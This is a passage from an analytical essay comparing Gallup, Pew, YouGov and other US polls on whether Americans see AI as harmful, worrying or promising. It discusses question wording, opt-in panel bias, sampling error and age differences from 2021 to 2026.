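Harris's unscreened 58% is 16 points higher than the share of Ipsos respondents who called AI good (42%), although Ipsos also asked about society and also left almost no room for a middle answer. Some of the difference may be real change, because the polls were a year apart and Quinnipiac's harm share rose over much the same period. The rest could come from the five-year horizon or from the sample. Harris reports a Bayesian credible interval instead of a margin of sampling error, which pollsters usually do when they have not selected respondents at random. Roser's rule would exclude such a survey whatever it found.

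Having too many heavy AI users in the sample would not be enough to explain the 70%. Among the heaviest users in Annenberg's June–July survey, 29% expected a positive impact on the country, 29% expected a negative one, and 37% expected equal positive and negative effects. Even if everyone in that 37% had expected a positive impact instead, the positive share would have been 66%.

Like Just Capital's survey, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) found no lead for AI's critics. It asked whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad, and in December, 41% said good and 40% said bad. Naming a familiar chatbot may have led people to think of something they find useful.

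On the broad question of whether AI is good or bad for society, I trust the Ipsos result more than Just Capital's because Ipsos used a random, unscreened sample. Even among Just Capital's respondents, about 58% expected AI to increase unemployment, and only 32% thought companies' use of it benefits workers.

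## Whether Pew and YouGov show the same trend

Pew and YouGov only partly match Gallup's trend. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points in 2024, but the Pew Research Center's closest measure barely moved that year. YouGov's figures swung widely, mostly between Gallup's surveys. The pollsters agree most closely on adults under 30, who became much more negative about AI in all three series.

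### A judgment, a feeling and a forecast

Gallup asks people whether AI does more harm than good. Pew asks how the growing use of AI makes them feel. YouGov asks them to forecast whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and Pew also asks for a forecast, covering the next 20 years.

Suppose Dana, a nurse, thinks today's AI does about as much harm as good, because it catches prescription errors but also spreads bad medical advice online. She gives Gallup the middle answer. Her hospital is adding AI tools faster than anyone can check them, so she tells Pew that she is more concerned than excited. But she expects hospitals to solve this problem eventually, so she tells YouGov that the effects will be somewhat positive. These answers are consistent with each other, and if her hospital adds tools more slowly next year, she may change only the one she gives Pew.

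People also answer differently depending on whether the question is about AI's effects so far or its future effects. In late 2024, 28% of a YouGov sample thought AI's effect on society had been negative so far, and 34% of the same sample expected its future effects to be negative.

### Pew's concern question

Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The yearly results appear in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

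| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) measures the rise in concern from 2021, when the question was worded differently. The 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining that they learn tasks people typically do, such as recognizing speech. The change in wording doesn't matter much here, because the first result with the new wording was only a point higher. Nearly all of the rise came in the eight months after December 2022, while the wording stayed the same.

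Gallup first asked about harm and good in the middle of those eight months, so it has no figure from before the rise in concern. Monmouth's January 2023 poll is a rough substitute, and its harm share of 41% was about the same as Gallup's in May. Concern may therefore have jumped while the harm share stayed the same, although Monmouth's margin of error was wide.

Concern hardly changed after 2023. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, a change between two surveys needs to exceed about 2.5 points to stand out from sampling error, and no change since 2023 has been that large. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

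The 20-year forecast in the same document is from February 2026. Among 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI's impact on society to be negative, 16% expected it to be positive, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% were not sure. Pew lists no earlier results for this question, so these results don't show a trend.

Pew does have a trend for jobs. The share expecting AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. The corresponding share on Gallup's jobs question also rose over those two years, by four points. Pew and Gallup evidently can detect the same trend when they ask about the same thing.

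### YouGov's forecasts

YouGov's main series asks whether the effects of AI on society "will be" very positive, somewhat positive, neither positive nor negative, somewhat negative or very negative. People can also say they are not sure. The table combines the two positive answers and the two negative ones. A dash means YouGov's write-up gives no figure.

| Survey dates | Adult citizens surveyed | Negative | Neither | Positive |
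|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 34% | – | 35% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 40% | – | 30% |
| April 2025 | – | 41% | – | – |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 47% | 16% | 26% |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 1,122 | 45% | 16% | 32% |
| January 8–10, 2026 | 1,133 | 49% | 18% | 26% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 46% | 17% | 31% |

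Each poll has a margin of about 4 points, so a change between two of them has to exceed about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The fall during 2024 and the 13-point rise from December 2024 to June 2025 were both larger than that. YouGov (2025) accurately described the negative share as having "steadily increased" over those months, but the rise started from the lowest figure in the series. The June figure was only five points above the 42% that YouGov found in March 2024, which is within sampling error. The four-point difference between March 2024 and spring 2026, the date of YouGov's *AI* (2026), is also within sampling error.

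YouGov also polls for *The Economist*, using different answer choices. For a question about AI's effects on the economy, The Economist/YouGov (2026) offered "entirely positive", "more positive than negative", "equally positive and negative", "more negative than positive" and "entirely negative". YouGov reported that in a March 2026 Economist poll, 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, 16% mostly or entirely positive, and 27% equally positive and negative.

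| YouGov question, spring 2026 | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neither positive nor negative" | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| "Equally positive and negative" | 47% | 27% | 16% |

The negative shares are nearly the same, but the positive share is about half as large in the Economist version. Someone who expects a few benefits can call AI's effects "somewhat positive" without weighing them against the harms. The Economist version asks respondents to weigh the two, and some mild optimists then seem to choose "equally". The same pattern is suspected in Gallup's middle group. The two versions therefore don't belong in one series, where optimism would appear to fall from 26% in January to 16% in March and then nearly double within weeks.

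A third version of the question has no trend yet, but YouGov (2026) asked it on May 9–11, 2026, during Gallup's wave. YouGov found that 51% were pessimistic and 25% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

### What an opt-in panel does to a trend

Roser left opt-in polls such as YouGov's out of the comparison of five surveys because of the risk of bias. YouGov tries to reduce this risk through how it selects and weights respondents. For the March 2024 poll, it drew a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and used panel members who resembled them, a method it calls sample matching. It then weighted the results by age, education, past votes, party and other factors.

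Matching and weighting can only correct for the traits they use. Weighting by past vote is very useful in election polls but corrects little in polls about AI, because the two parties' voters have similar views of it. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 52% of Kamala Harris voters and 46% of Donald Trump voters expected negative effects. Views differ far more by AI use. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 17% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected negative effects, compared with 50% of everyone else. YouGov does not list AI use among the traits it weights by.

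A bias of this kind distorts a level more than a trend. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the true shares at two dates, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the panel's errors, the change that the polls measure is

$$(T_2+b_2)-(T_1+b_1)=(T_2-T_1)+(b_2-b_1)$$

If the error is the same both times, it drops out.

Suppose the share of weekly AI users in YouGov's panel was twice their share of the population. Weekly users made up 28% of the sample in March 2025 and 32% in June. In June, 27% of them expected negative effects, which implies that about 56% of everyone else did. Halving the weekly users' share would raise the overall percentage expecting negative effects from 40% to about 45% in March and from 47% to about 52% in June. YouGov's figures would therefore be about five points too low in both months, but the rise between them would be about the same.

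The error could change over time if YouGov recruited members in new ways, or if more members began using chatbots to fill in questionnaires. That is a reason to put less weight on jumps between consecutive polls, such as the six points from April to June 2025, than on the general direction over a year or two.

Random recruitment does not remove the problem either. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 86% for the June survey, but only 3% when the calculation includes people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out.

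In this comparison, YouGov's panel doesn't seem biased in favor of AI. The Economist version and Pew's 20-year forecast both offer "equally positive and negative" as an answer, and they were asked about a month apart. Both found 16% positive, but YouGov's negative share was seven points higher. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which also used a random sample, found 42% negative and 17% positive. The questions differ in time horizon and wording, so the panel may not be the cause of the gap, but the gap doesn't fit the idea that people who join online panels are unusually fond of technology.

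### Where the series agree and where they part

| Year | Gallup: more harm than good | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: negative forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% (May) | 52% (July–August) | – |
| 2024 | 31% (April–May) | 51% (August) | 42% (March), 34% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 31% (May) | 50% (June) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August) |
| 2026 | 39% (May) | 52% (June) | 49% (January), 46% (March–April) |

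Negative forecasts rose while Gallup's figure was flat, mostly because the polls were taken at different times. The YouGov polls closest to Gallup's 2024 and 2025 waves found 42% and 41%, so YouGov also measured almost no change between those dates. The fall to 34% and most of the recovery happened between the two waves, where an annual survey can't detect them. The jump to 47% came seven weeks after Gallup finished its 2025 wave.

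From spring 2025 to spring 2026, Gallup's series rose by eight points, YouGov's by five and Pew's by two, although only Gallup's rise exceeds its margin of error. Quinnipiac's harm share rose by 11 points over roughly the same period.

The main conflict is over 2024, when the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points in Gallup's survey, while the share who said they were concerned fell by one point in Pew's. The margin of error for the difference between those changes is about 3.8 points, so chance does not plausibly explain a difference of eight. Neither pollster changed its question between the two years. Pew began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024, but it was already reaching people who were offline by lending tablets to panel members without internet access.

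Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gallup ran its 2023 survey almost three months before Pew ran its own. If concern peaked that spring and eased by August, Pew would have missed the peak, and it has no spring figure to test this.

The difference between judging AI harmful and feeling uneasy about it explains more. YouGov has asked about AI's effect on society now as well as in the future, which is closer to Gallup's present-tense "does". The share of YouGov respondents who called the effect negative fell from 35% in June 2023 to 28% by late 2024. The wording may have differed between the two polls, but the fall suggests that fewer people thought AI was doing harm, as Gallup found, even though their unease about its spread had not faded.

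### Young and old

The Gallup and Pew results conflict even less when split by age. Pew's figures for people aged 30 and over come from the same calculation as Gallup's.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, Gallup (more harm) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Under 30, Pew (more concerned) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 and over, Gallup (derived) | about 43% | about 32% | about 30% | about 37% |
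| 30 and over, Pew (derived) | about 55% | about 54% | about 51% | about 51% |

The two series are very similar among young adults. Both fell by three points in 2024 and then rose by at least eight points in each of the next two years. The disagreement comes almost entirely from people over 30. Their harm share fell by about 11 points in 2024 and rose by about seven in 2026, while their concern never moved by more than about three points in a year. This makes it less likely that the disagreement was caused by something that would affect all ages alike, such as the changes in Gallup's questionnaire.

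Pew's total is nearly flat, but concern changed sharply in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12, from 59% to 47%, among those aged 50 to 64. Even with only 200 respondents in each group, changes of that size would exceed sampling error. Among people 65 and over, concern was 59% in 2026, close to its 2023 level.

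Older people's feelings about AI appear to differ from their forecasts more than young people's do. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), 35% of adults 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 48% of adults under 30. When Pew asked about feelings four months later, the older group was more concerned than the younger one. The gap between feeling and forecast was 24 points for the oldest group and seven for the youngest. Uncertainty accounts for part of this, since 21% of the oldest group were unsure about AI's impact, compared with only 8% of the youngest. Among those who gave a forecast, about 44% of the oldest group and 52% of the youngest expected a negative impact, which narrows the difference between them from 13 points to eight.

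YouGov found the opposite age pattern at first. In late 2024, 48% of people 65 and over expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 31% of younger adults. Older people were still somewhat more negative in August 2025, but by January 2026 the youngest group was more negative than they were.

| YouGov: negative forecast | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 44% | 56% |
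| Ages 30–44 | 37% | 45% |
| Ages 45–64 | 50% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 48% | 50% |

Fewer than 300 people under 30 took part each time, so the margin of error for their 12-point rise is about 11 points. Still, the direction matches Gallup and Pew, and the rise explains most of the apparent contradiction between YouGov's 2025 result and Pew's forecast of February 2026, because young people's views changed between the two polls. Gallup had found young adults the most negative group as early as May 2025, when older people were still more negative on Pew's and YouGov's questions.

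Young adults are also the most frequent users of AI, which makes their pessimism harder to explain. In March 2025, half of those under 30 used it at least weekly, compared with 23% of older adults, and weekly users were much more hopeful than others. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that young people use AI more without viewing it more favorably. Part of the explanation may be that regular users were becoming more pessimistic. The share of YouGov's weekly users who expected negative effects rose from 17% in March 2025 to 27% in June, slightly more than sampling error would explain.
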